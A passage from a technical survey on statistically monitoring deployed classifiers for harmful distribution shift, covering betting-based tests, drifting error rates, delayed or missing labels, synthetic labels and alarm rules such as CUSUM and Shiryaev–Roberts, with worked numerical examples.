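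These results support the distinction between harmful and benign shifts. But in each corrupted stream, the corruption began with the first monitored image, so the running risk was the same as the current risk. The experiments therefore don't show how the monitor behaves when a shift follows a long normal period.

### When the error rate drifts

The betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assumes that each case has the same expected loss, given the cases before it, and drift breaks this assumption. A gambler who adapts her bets can bet nothing while errors are rare and heavily once they become common. Her capital can then reach 40 while the average risk since launch is still within the tolerance, which would be a false alarm for a test of the running risk.

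For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a lower bound from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018). It is calculated by predicting each loss from the average of the earlier ones and adding up the squared prediction errors. The larger this sum, the further the bound sits below the observed average. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, the betting bound was generally tighter only for small samples, so allowing for drift did little to loosen the bound on longer streams. The 2018 bound has no simple formula and needs a numerical solver. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives a bound that has a simple formula and also allows a drifting mean.

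In a simulation of drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas started class 1 at 25% of cases, its share at launch, and raised it by 10 percentage points every 200 cases, up to 85%. The monitor consistently detected the harmful rise in the running risk, which is the average error rate since the start. However, the running risk lagged well behind the current error rate. With their settings, the current error rate passes the tolerance at the 401st case, and the running risk passes it at about the 950th.

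### How normal cases dilute the running risk

The lag grows with the length of the normal period. Suppose the classifier handles 10,000 cases at its launch error rate of 5%, which gives 500 errors, and the error rate then jumps to 25%. After k more cases, the running risk exceeds 10% if

(500 + 0.25k) / (10,000 + k) > 0.10.

This simplifies to 0.15k > 500, so k must be more than 3,333. By then the classifier has made about 833 errors since the shift, when it would have made about 167 at the launch rate. For these two error rates, the lag is always a third of the normal period, so a monitor that has run for a million normal cases would need more than 333,000 shifted ones.

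The alarm comes later still, because the lower bound must pass the 11.5% alarm line, not just 10%. The average alone takes nearly 4,900 shifted cases to reach that line, and the lower bound is below the average.

None of this contradicts the guarantee, which limits false alarms but not detection delay. The running risk is the right quantity to track for some purposes. If a contract requires an average error rate below 10% over the year, a good first half makes up for some errors in the second. An operator who wants to know whether the classifier is safe to use today needs another measure.

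One remedy is to restart the test regularly or to run several tests with different starting points. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related idea to harmful shifts (see the section on alarm levels). Another remedy is to average over a window of recent cases. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent 1,024. In the running example, the average error rate over that window passes 10% after 256 shifted cases, however long the normal period was.

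Lamaakal and colleagues let their system act normally only while an upper bound on the recent risk is below the limit, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas let the model continue until a lower bound exceeds the limit. The first rule is safer when mistakes do serious harm, but a shortage of labelled cases can then stop a model that is working well.

### Testing the risk at every step

Timans and colleagues change the null hypothesis instead. They fix a limit r on the risk and test whether

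E[loss of case t | all earlier cases] ≤ r at every t.

A single case with an expected loss above the limit makes this hypothesis false, even if earlier performance was good. In practice, the test can detect a violation only if it lasts long enough for evidence to build up. An alarm is evidence that the risk was above the limit at some time, but not that it still is.

The losses must lie between 0 and 1, and the correct answer must be known soon after each decision, but the cases need not be independent. As in the first section, each case multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(loss − r), and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm.

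Timans and colleagues choose each bet from the average a and the variance v of past losses:

λ = (a − r) / (v + (a − r)²).

They cap λ at half of its largest permitted value, and set it to 0 if the average past loss is below the limit. With r = 10% and past losses that average 25%, λ is about 0.71. A wrong answer then multiplies the capital by 1.64 and a right answer by 0.93. The capital would typically take about 44 cases to reach 20, compared with 32 for the best fixed bet, but choosing that fixed bet requires the gambler to know the new error rate in advance.

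Setting λ to 0 when the average is low protects her capital during normal operation. If she instead made the best fixed bet against the 11.5% line through 10,000 normal cases, she would lose so much that her capital would need about 17,000 shifted cases to reach 40. Timans and colleagues derive a bound on the worst-case delay for a fixed bet, and it also grows with the length of the normal period.

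But the rule brings dilution back in another way. If a is the average of all past losses, it stays below 10% for the first 3,333 shifted cases in the example, and the gambler bets nothing until then. So changing the null hypothesis is not enough to prevent dilution.

Timans and colleagues use a sliding window, so that a and v reflect only recent cases. With a window of 50, the average passes 10% after about 13 shifted cases. The gambler loses some money in normal times, because a window occasionally contains six or more errors by chance and she bets. Over 10,000 normal cases, this would typically reduce her capital to about 1% of its starting value. Even so, by a rough calculation, her capital would reach 20 after about 150 shifted cases.

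The guarantee still holds if the window affects only the size of the bets, because each bet then depends only on the past. If the operator also removed old gains and losses from the capital, the guarantee would no longer hold, because unlucky streaks could repeatedly look like strong evidence.

Timans and colleagues take the limit as given, but an operator can combine their test with an estimated launch rate. The operator sets the limit r to the alarm line U_S + ε and raises the alarm when the test statistic reaches 1/δ_T. By the same union bound as before, the total false-alarm probability is at most δ_S + δ_T.

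### How the test performed

Timans and colleagues ran three main experiments, each with a limit of 10% on the risk and a false-alarm limit of 10%:

- In outlier detection, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had to flag images of house numbers as outliers. The share of outliers rose in steps of 5 points, and the loss counted both missed outliers and ordinary photographs flagged by mistake.
- In the satellite experiment, a classifier trained on images of land use from 2002 to 2012 gave sets of answers for images from 2013 to 2017. The loss was miscoverage.
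- In the turbine experiment, a model trained on a healthy naval gas turbine predicted the wear of its compressor as the machine aged. The loss was again miscoverage.

Each experiment monitored about 100 candidate thresholds for flagging an outlier or deciding the size of a set, and was repeated 50 times. The table gives the mean delay, measured in number of cases, with bets based on either the full history or the last 50 cases. The empirical-Bernstein monitor is another betting test, similar to one of the bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas considered. The plain average raises an alarm as soon as the observed average loss exceeds 10%, with no allowance for chance.

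| Experiment | History used | Timans and colleagues' test | Empirical-Bernstein monitor | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | all | 563 | 807 | 408 |
| Outliers | last 50 | 349 | 833 | 77 |
| Satellite images | all | 262 | 324 | 166 |
| Satellite images | last 50 | 239 | 334 | 101 |
| Turbine | all | 1,416 | 3,527 | 1,373 |
| Turbine | last 50 | 394 | 1,077 | 146 |

The window helped most in the turbine experiment, where it cut the delay of Timans and colleagues' test by almost three quarters. Shortening the window from the last 50 cases to the last 10 made the delay slightly longer in all three experiments, probably because so few losses are a poor guide to the next bet.

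The plain average was fastest, but its false alarms make it unreliable. In the outlier experiment with a window of 50, its false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted 10% for 71% of the thresholds. Alarms before the true violation also count as negative delays, which makes its mean delay look shorter than it is. Timans and colleagues' test and the empirical-Bernstein monitor raised no false alarms in any of the reported settings. This agrees with the guarantee and suggests that a less cautious test could be faster.

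The comparison doesn't show how much better the test is than Podkopaev and Ramdas's full procedure. The plain average lacks their confidence bound, and the empirical-Bernstein monitor doesn't use the bound they recommend for drifting data. The delays also varied widely between thresholds and runs. For the satellite images, the mean delay was 262 cases, with a standard deviation of 313.

Timans and colleagues also tried averaging the evidence over batches of cases that arrive together. In the outlier experiment with a window of 50, batches of 10 reduced the delay from 349 steps to 176. But each step used 10 labels, so the alarm came after about 1,760 labelled cases instead of 349. Batches are therefore useful when time is short and labels are easy to get.

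Monitoring many thresholds at once shows the operator which ones the evidence has ruled out. An operator who switches to one of the remaining thresholds may be choosing one that is just as bad but has too little evidence against it so far. To show that a threshold is safe, the operator has to bet in the other direction, with a multiplier of 1 + λ(r − loss), so that the capital grows when losses are below r. Timans and colleagues point out that a threshold shown to be safe in this way is sure to stay safe only if the distribution stays fixed.

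## Monitoring when correct answers are scarce, late or missing

The risk monitors in the previous section receive the correct answer to each case soon after the model acts, but few deployments work like that. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repaid, and nobody may ever check the answers a classifier gave on its own. An operator can still monitor the error rate with fewer labels, but each way of doing so either takes longer or requires an extra assumption.

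| Option | True labels from live cases | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for late labels | All of them, after a delay | Right and wrong answers enter the test on the same schedule |
| Audit at random | A random sample | The sample is random, and the auditors are right |
| Add synthetic labels | A few at each step | The same as for audits, but nothing about the model that supplies the synthetic labels |
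| Monitor without labels | None | Warning signs of error are still about as reliable as they were at launch |

### Waiting for late labels

The monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas also works when labels arrive late and in batches. The operator enters each batch when it is complete, and the limit on false alarms still holds. The wait for a complete batch adds to the detection delay.

Suppose the classifier acts alone on 100 cases a day and the correct answers arrive 30 days later. With the 11.5% alarm line from the previous section, the monitor needs about 53 labelled cases to detect a rise in the error rate to 25%. If labels arrived immediately, the classifier would make about 13 errors before the alarm. With the 30-day wait, it handles about 3,050 cases before the alarm and gets about 760 of them wrong. A better test can shorten only the half-day it takes to accumulate the 53 cases, not the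 30-day wait for their labels.

Late labels can also cause false alarms if errors are reported sooner than correct answers are confirmed. Suppose customers report a wrong answer within a day, while the operator counts an answer as right only after 30 days without a complaint. The first labels to arrive are then all errors. With the bet from the first section, four complaints in a row would be enough to raise an alarm. The operator can prevent this by holding each day's cases for 30 days and then entering them all together.

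### Auditing a random sample

If labels are expensive, the operator can have a person check a random sample of the cases the classifier handled alone. The gambler bets only on the audited cases, and her capital stays the same for the rest. If the operator audits 5% of cases, collecting the 53 labels takes about 1,060 cases.

The sample has to be random because auditors who pick suspicious cases will find a higher error rate than the classifier's average. Lamaakal and colleagues draw the cases to label uniformly at random from a window of recent data, or from each subgroup separately if they want a guarantee for each one. An operator can audit some kinds of cases more often, but then has to weight each audited case by one over its chance of selection. An error in a group with a 1-in-20 chance of an audit counts 20 times, and such large weights make the estimate noisier.

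Auditing at a constant rate is wasteful, because the operator needs few labels while all is well and many after a shift. An operator could instead audit in short bursts, continue while errors keep turning up, and pause when they don't. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves a limit on all rules that decide when to audit from earlier audit results alone. If such a rule audits a share b of cases in normal operation, its worst-case delay is at least about

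(cases needed for the evidence) + 1/b.

The second term is the wait for the next audit. If the operator checks every 100th case and the shift comes just after a check, 99 cases pass before the next one. With b = 1% and 53 cases of evidence, the two terms add up to about 150 cases, while auditing at a constant 1% would take about 5,300. The 150 is a rough guide because Cao derives the bound for very strict alarm levels and rare audits, and leaves open whether any rule can reach it.

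### When only deferred cases have labels

When a classifier defers cases to a person, the person's answers serve as labels. Suppose it receives 1,000 cases a day, decides 700 alone and defers 300. The operator gets 300 labels a day without audits, but none are for the 700 cases the classifier decided alone. Its error rate on those could rise from 5% to 25% while the deferred cases looked the same.

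Cao gives a general condition for audits that cover only some of the cases. The operator can establish that the overall error rate is above a limit only if the errors in the audited cases make up a larger share of all cases than the limit allows. Otherwise the overall rate could still be within the limit, because the classifier might have made no errors on the unaudited cases. Suppose the operator set a 10% limit on the classifier's errors over all 1,000 cases, counting the answers it would have given on the deferred ones. The classifier would have to be wrong on more than a third of the deferred cases before their labels alone could show a violation.

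In the running example, the limit applies to the cases that the classifier handles alone, so labels on deferred cases provide no evidence. The operator has to audit some of the accepted cases. Auditing a random 5% of them, or 35 a day, would provide the 53 labels in about a day and a half.

### Correcting a second model's labels

Audits leave most cases unchecked. A second model can label those cases cheaply, but its labels may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to correct the resulting bias. At each step, the monitor receives a small labelled sample and a larger unlabelled one. The second model gives every case a synthetic label. The true loss compares the monitored model's answer with the true label, and the synthetic loss compares it with the synthetic label.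 The estimated risk for that step is

η × (average synthetic loss on the unlabelled cases) + (average true loss on the labelled cases) − η × (average synthetic loss on the labelled cases),

where the weight η, which is at least 0, sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. With η = 0, it is the ordinary average over the true labels.

Suppose the second model disagrees with the classifier on 48 of 300 unlabelled cases, or 16%. A person checks 20 other cases and finds that the classifier got 5 wrong, or 25%. The second model disagrees with the classifier on only 3 of those 20, or 15%, because it repeats some of the classifier's mistakes. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 16% + 25% − 15% = 26%, compared with 16% from the second model's labels alone.

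The estimate is unbiased because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. If the expected synthetic loss is S and the true risk is R, the expected value of the estimate is ηS + R − ηS = R, however poor the second model is. The operator must choose η from earlier data. If η depended on the current cases, it could be correlated with their synthetic losses, and the two ηS terms might no longer cancel.

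The cancellation fails if the labelled cases differ systematically from the rest. Labels from deferred cases can't correct the second model's mistakes on accepted ones, so this method needs random audits too.

Zhang and colleagues average the estimates from all steps so far and compute a lower bound on the running risk that allows for drift. They use the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

### How much time the synthetic labels save

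Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true label and 15 synthetic ones at each step. In one experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy photographs, and a larger network supplied the synthetic labels. In the other, a small language model answered questions from several benchmarks, including medical exams. From step 200 on, the researchers added harder questions that the model couldn't answer. The table gives approximate average alarm times, in steps.

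| Task | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language-model answers | 280 | 500 | 530 |

With synthetic labels, the alarm came 160 steps after the risk passed the limit instead of 200 for images, and 220 steps instead of 250 for language-model answers. Since each step uses one true label, this saved about 40 and 30 human labels, a modest gain that requires running a second model on every case. The error budget was generous at 25%, with 5% for the source risk and 20% for the stream, which allows a false alarm in up to a quarter of deployments where nothing is wrong. Both methods would be slower with a 5% budget.

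The gain depends on the second model. For the language-model answers, using GPT-4.1 brought the average alarm forward to about step 450, while using a three-billion-parameter model brought it forward only to step 509. With η fixed at 1, the alarm with the smaller model came at step 528, almost the same as with true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore re-estimate η from the last 60 steps, choosing the value that minimises the variance of the estimate. The monitored model can also supply the synthetic labels if the loss uses its stated probabilities. In the image task, this gave an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

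Even a good second model may help little, because the confidence bound has to allow for a wider range of values. An average of true losses lies between 0 and 1, but the corrected estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay that accounts for this wider range. To apply it to the running example, suppose the classifier's error rate is 25%, and the second model disagrees with 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Each step has one true label and 15 synthetic ones, and the alarm line is 11.5%.

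| Weight η | Variance of one step's estimate | Approximate delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (true labels alone) | 0.188 | 111 |
| 0.35 | 0.113 | 102 |
| 0.73 (smallest variance) | 0.085 | 113 |

The weight that minimizes the variance cuts it by more than half, but the alarm comes slightly later than with no synthetic labels. A smaller weight shortens the delay by about nine steps. The delays are longer than the 53 cases quoted earlier because the formula uses a more conservative bound, suited to drifting data.

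Synthetic labels also don't prevent the dilution of the running risk described in the previous section. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python package glide, simulates a customer-support assistant whose rate of made-up answers should stay below 30%. Each week, a language model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The true rate is 28% for 15 weeks and then climbs to 63% over the next 30 weeks. The average rate since the start passes 30% in week 25, but the monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the current rate is already about 55%.

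When some steps have no true labels, Zhang and colleagues use a bound that doesn't need them. The guarantee then depends partly on that bound's assumptions.

### Predicting errors without new labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on a given input. This can be easier than predicting the correct answer, for instance if the first model fails mainly on one recognisable group. The monitor works as follows:

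1. Train the error estimator on labelled data from before deployment.
2. On other labelled data, choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones. The estimator flags every case whose predicted error is above it.
3. Measure how often the estimator flags a case that the first model got right.
4. During deployment, subtract this rate from the share of cases that the estimator flags. The result serves as a lower bound on the share of wrong answers.
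5. Allow for sampling error, and raise an alarm if the bound is above the alarm line.

Suppose the estimator flagged 8% of the validation cases and was right about half of them, so it flagged 4% of cases by mistake. It now flags 24% of live cases. If it still flags no more than 4% by mistake, the classifier is wrong on at least 20% of cases, well above the 10% limit. But the new cases may only look hard, and if the classifier gets most of them right, mistaken flags have become more common and the alarm may be false.

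The guarantee therefore assumes that the share of mistaken flags, averaged over the deployment so far, never exceeds its level before deployment. When Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption on their test data, it held for only about half of the shifts. In the other half, the excess was often less than 1 percentage point. Subtracting the excess from the lower bound would restore the guarantee, but measuring the excess requires true labels.

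In their largest experiment on real shifts, they trained models to predict whether people in one US state earned over $50,000, using census data from 2014. They then applied each model to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which averaged the predicted errors without a threshold, detected 1%. On thousands of artificial shifts in four other datasets, the monitor detected 83%, and 11% of its alarms were false.

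These figures come from a more sensitive version of the test, which checks only for a rise in the errors that the estimator can detect, so its guarantee covers only that rise. The estimators were poor at predicting the size of errors, so it is encouraging that the method worked at all. But it missed about half of the harmful shifts between states, so an operator can't take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model is safe.

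### Monitoring a model that adapts during use

Some systems use test-time adaptation, which updates the model on incoming inputs without labels. This can keep the model accurate for longer, but it can also ruin it. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor such models without new labels. The method flags cases where the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus its highest class probability, is above a threshold, rather than training an error estimator.

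Adapting a model can change the scale of its uncertainty estimates. One common method trains the model to be more confident, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer cases even if errors became more common. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each updated model on the same 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment and reset the threshold to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

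Their assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues. Mistaken flags may become more common, provided that

mistaken flags now ≤ mistaken flags before deployment + errors the monitor now misses,

where each term is a share of all cases and the two current shares are averages over the deployment so far. Every missed error makes the true error rate higher than the flags suggest, which leaves room for an extra mistaken flag. For error rates, rearranging this inequality gives exactly the statement that the lower bound is correct. The assumption thus explains what could go wrong, but it gives no independent reason to trust the bound.

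Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods, using a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the rise in error rate and a false-alarm limit of 20%. On photographs with severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every method. It also detected a harmful change in school yearbook portraits taken decades after the training images. It raised no alarm on normal photographs or on newer satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance.

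In another test, the researchers set the learning rate so high that the model soon gave every image the same label. The monitor detected this shortly after the error rate passed the limit, even though it relied only on information from the failing model. Uncertainty was a poor warning sign for methods that adapt only the model's last layer, so the researchers had to use the distance to the nearest class prototype instead.

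The assumption held most of the time in these experiments. The main exception was a model that did not adapt, for which the assumption failed throughout under severe noise. The procedure never resets the threshold for such a model.

Zhang and colleagues included this label-free monitor in their experiment on noisy images, where the classifier also did not adapt. The monitor never raised an alarm in the period they studied, although the running risk passed the limit at step 600. This is probably because the classifier made many of its new errors with high confidence, so the monitor missed them and its lower bound stayed far below the true risk. The noise was also milder than in the severe test of Schirmer and colleagues. The two results suggest that label-free monitoring can detect some large failures quickly but is unreliable for moderate ones.

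### What inputs alone cannot reveal

Suppose a bank changes its lending rules, so that a quarter of the applications its classifier approves should now be refused. The mix of applications stays the same, so the classifier gives the same answers with the same confidence. The outputs of an error estimator or second model trained on the old rules don't change either. Everything a label-free monitor can compute therefore has the same distribution as before.

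Such a monitor is exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as if nothing had changed. If its chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, its chance of detecting the new errors is also at most 5%. Cao proves that in this situation the inputs also can't help the operator choose when to audit, so the delay of evidence plus 1/b still applies.

An operator can learn more from the inputs by assuming how the data change. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes a label shift, in which only the frequencies of the classes change. Suppose a classifier reports a disease in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If the share of patients with the disease rises from 25% to 75%, the share of positive reports rises from 27.5% to 62.5%. Under this assumption, the operator can calculate how common the disease is from the share of positive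 reports.

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) makes the same general point, that a monitor without labels can detect more than covariate shift under suitable assumptions. But a new variant of the disease with different symptoms would violate the assumption in this example, and the operator would need true labels to detect that.

### Letting the inputs trigger audits

Inputs are more useful for deciding when to request labels than for raising the alarm. Cao's main method tracks the average input and requests every label when that average moves away from its usual value. Only the labels count as evidence of harm, so a harmless change in the inputs can't push the false alarm rate above the stated limit. If a harmful shift also changes the inputs, requesting labels this way removes most of the wait for the next audit. Cao proves this saving for normally distributed inputs.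 A second version spends part of the budget on audits that don't depend on the inputs, to cover shifts that leave the inputs unchanged.

Census data show why the labels are still necessary. Cao took a model that predicts income in California and applied it to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The average inputs moved by a similar amount in both places, so an alarm based on the size of the input shift would not have distinguished between them. But the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

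The method can require many audits after a harmless shift, because its budget limits them only while the inputs look normal. In Cao's experiments, a lasting harmless shift made it request almost every label. Once an operator has audited enough of the new cases to know that the error rate is acceptable, they can reset the trigger to compare later inputs with the shifted inputs. Resetting it doesn't weaken the false-alarm limit, provided that the operator decides whether to audit each case before seeing the correct answer.

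## Setting the alarm level: false alarms against detection delay

Every monitor described so far raises an alarm when some measure of evidence reaches a set level. A higher level reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Before setting it, the operator has to choose between two limits on false alarms, because one of them makes the monitor slower to detect a shift the longer it has been running.

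### A lifetime cap or a run length

Ville's inequality provides a lifetime cap, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The alternative is to set a minimum for the average run length, the expected number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A monitor with an average run length of a million cases will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually, but it will do so rarely.

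The average time to a false alarm is a poor guide to any one deployment. Vovk and colleagues set a monitor to run for an average of at least a million cases before a false alarm, and tested it on 100,000 simulated streams without a shift. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million cases, but half of the false alarms came before case 781,000 and a quarter before case 320,000. This is almost exactly the spread we would see if a false alarm had the same small chance of happening at every case.

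A lifetime cap makes sense when one false alarm would have very serious consequences, such as taking a medical device off the market. If a false alarm takes a day to check, the operator can probably tolerate one every few years in return for faster detection.

### How quiet periods drain the capital

Fair bets keep the gambler's expected capital at 1, but her typical capital shrinks. Suppose each bet multiplies her capital by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. One win and one loss leave her with 0.75, and 100 of each leave her with less than a trillionth of what she started with. The expected value stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs end with enormous sums.

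The Simple Jumper, the betting method from the wine experiments, accumulates small losses in the same way. Vovk and colleagues found that its median capital after a million simulated normal cases was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, with half of the runs ending between 10⁻¹⁷³² and 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁸. If a shift came at that point and every later p-value were 0, each case would multiply the capital by almost 1.5, but the capital would still take about 10,000 cases to return to 1.

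Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for the conditional conformal martingale, which charges each bet for the uncertainty in the reference sample. If the gambler always makes the same bet, the expected delay grows in proportion to the number of normal cases before the shift. With 1,000 reference scores, a charge of 0.039 and a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 normal cases, their bound gives a delay of more than 650 cases. Shaer and colleagues' original method does better because it adapts its bets. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, though, its median delay rose from 24 cases when the shift was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 cases.

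### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The operator can avoid most of this delay by looking at how much the capital has risen recently instead of how high it is. Write Sₙ for the capital after n cases. The ratio Sₙ/Sᵢ is what a dollar staked just after case i would be worth now, and the losses before case i cancel out of it. Two classical rules combine these ratios. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, takes the largest:

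γₙ = max(Sₙ/S₀, Sₙ/S₁, …, Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁).

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds them up:

ψₙ = Sₙ/S₀ + Sₙ/S₁ + … + Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁.

The operator raises the alarm when the chosen statistic reaches a level C. Both rules require a capital that never falls to exactly 0.

There is no need to store all the ratios. A new case multiplies every old ratio by the same factor, Lₙ = Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁, and adds one new ratio, which is Lₙ itself. Starting from γ₀ = ψ₀ = 0, this gives

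γₙ = Lₙ × max(γₙ₋₁, 1) and ψₙ = Lₙ × (ψₙ₋₁ + 1).

These recursions also solve the numerical problem mentioned earlier, when the Jumper's capital fell to about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can store. They use only the latest multiplier, which has an ordinary size, so a program doesn't need to store Sₙ. A program that does track Sₙ can reset it to 1 from time to time, as Vovk and colleagues did every 10,000 cases.

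The table shows the classifier monitored with the bet from the first section, which multiplies the capital by 2.5 after a wrong answer and by 5/6 after a right one. The table starts after 40 right answers in a row.

| Case | Answer | Capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | right | 0.0007 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| 41 | wrong | 0.0017 | 2.50 | 15.0 |
| 42 | right | 0.0014 | 2.08 | 13.3 |
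| 43 | wrong | 0.0035 | 5.21 | 35.8 |
| 44 | wrong | 0.0089 | 13.02 | 92.0 |

After three errors in four cases, the capital is still far below 1, but CUSUM has risen as if the game had started at case 41. CUSUM would never have fallen below 0.83, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic would have stayed near 5, no matter how many right answers came before the errors.

### Why the run length is at least C

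The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the gambler's wealth if she receives a new dollar before every case and bets everything she has each time. If the null hypothesis is true, her bets have no expected gain. Because she receives one dollar per case, her expected wealth at any stopping time is then at most the expected number of cases so far. The alarm sounds once she has at least C dollars, so the expected number of cases before a false alarm is at least C.

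Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turn this argument into a general definition. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M whose expected value at any stopping time τ satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

when nothing has changed. An e-process has the fixed bound 1 in place of E[τ]. To build an e-detector, the operator starts a new e-process at every case and adds up all those started so far. CUSUM is also an e-detector because the largest of these e-processes can't exceed their sum.

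The definition also limits early false alarms. Suppose the operator stops at the alarm or at case n, whichever comes first. The sponsor has then paid at most n dollars, so the chance that the gambler has reached C dollars is at most n/C. With C = 1 million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 50,000 cases is at most 5%.

For the classifier, the true run length is usually much longer than C. The bet is exactly fair only if the error rate is 10%, in which case the expected value of ψₙ is n. At the launch rate of 5%, each case multiplies the gambler's money by about 0.92 on average, and the expected value of ψₙ levels off at 11.

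At the same alarm level, Shiryaev–Roberts never sounds the alarm later than CUSUM, and Shin and colleagues recommend it when the operator can't simulate normal data. The level C can be very cautious for CUSUM. In the extreme case where the gambler never bets, CUSUM stays at 1 forever, while the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is n after n cases. Conformal p-values are uniform whatever the distribution of the normal data, so they are easy to simulate. Vovk and colleagues used such simulations to set CUSUM levels for a planned model lifespan. One of their rules raises the alarm when CUSUM reaches 4n at case n, and 0.8% of simulated normal streams triggered it within a million cases. They estimate that after about 900 normal cases, this rule becomes more sensitive than waiting for a capital of 100.

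Shin and colleagues' method needs no model of the data. They tested it on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points difference in each game from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that no difference exceeded 80 points. The null hypothesis was that the team lost by at least one point on average, and they wanted to detect a rise to an average win of more than one point. With an alarm level of 1,000 games, or over ten regular seasons, the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first after returning to the team.

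An operator who doesn't know the new error rate can run several e-detectors with different bets and average them, because the average is also an e-detector. With K bets, the best one has to grow by at most an extra factor of K to raise the alarm. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of bets needed depends on the alarm level and on the gap between the normal and the shifted distributions.

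### The three rules on red wine

Vovk and colleagues compared the rules on the Wine Quality data, with 1,000 normal white wines before the switch to red. They set the alarm threshold at 100 for the plain capital, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1 million for Shiryaev–Roberts. The table gives the median delay, counted in red wines.

| Score | Plain capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
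| Signed error, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Signed error, support vector regression | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |

The delays are similar because, after 1,000 normal wines, both statistics happen to need about the same growth to reach their alarm levels. The plain capital typically has to grow 5,000-fold. By a rough calculation, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is in the hundreds by then, so it has to grow several thousandfold to reach a million.

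The rules' delays would differ more if the quiet period were longer. After 10,000 normal wines, the capital would be about 10⁻¹⁷. If it then grew at the same average rate as in the experiment, it would take about 360 red wines to reach 100 with the random forest's signed errors, while the other two rules' delays would stay about the same. The experiment shows that the two classical rules have no disadvantage on a short stream. Their advantage on a long stream is calculated, and the experiment didn't test it.

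### Comparing the stream with itself in reverse

Shekhar and Ramdas's *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* describes a different alarm rule, which needs neither a fixed limit nor a known launch rate. The operator keeps a confidence sequence for the error rate that starts with the first case. After each new case, the operator also builds a second sequence that starts with the newest case and works back to the first. If the error rate has been constant, both sequences should contain it. The alarm sounds when some interval from one sequence does not overlap some interval from the other.

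If each confidence sequence fails with probability at most α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. Guaranteeing an average run length of a million with this bound requires an α of about one in two million. The width of a confidence sequence depends on α only through the logarithm of 1/α, so even an α this small widens it only moderately. The bound on the expected detection delay doesn't grow with the length of the normal period.

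Shekhar and Ramdas also analyse a simpler rule that uses only the forward sequence and raises the alarm when its confidence intervals no longer share a common value. The chance that this rule ever raises a false alarm is at most α, but if the shift comes after T normal cases, the detection delay grows roughly as the square root of T. The normal cases dilute the evidence of the shift, as described in the section on tracking the error rate. The delay would grow in proportion to T if the confidence interval did not also narrow as cases accumulate.

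One test for harmful shifts compares a forward upper bound on the risk with a backward lower bound. It raises the alarm for any rise in risk, so an operator who tolerates a rise of 5 points would have to require a gap of that size between the bounds. The monitor also needs enough normal cases to estimate the baseline risk, and it can't detect a shift that was there from the start.

The comparison estimates when the change happened by finding the point where the two sequences are furthest apart. These estimates were accurate in simulations where the mean of a normal distribution rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 cases, although Shekhar and Ramdas don't prove that they must be. In the run they illustrate, the alarm came at case 1,264. The method needs more computation than the recursions because each new case requires a new pass over the history. Running the backward check less often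 would reduce the computation.

### Spreading one stake over all start times

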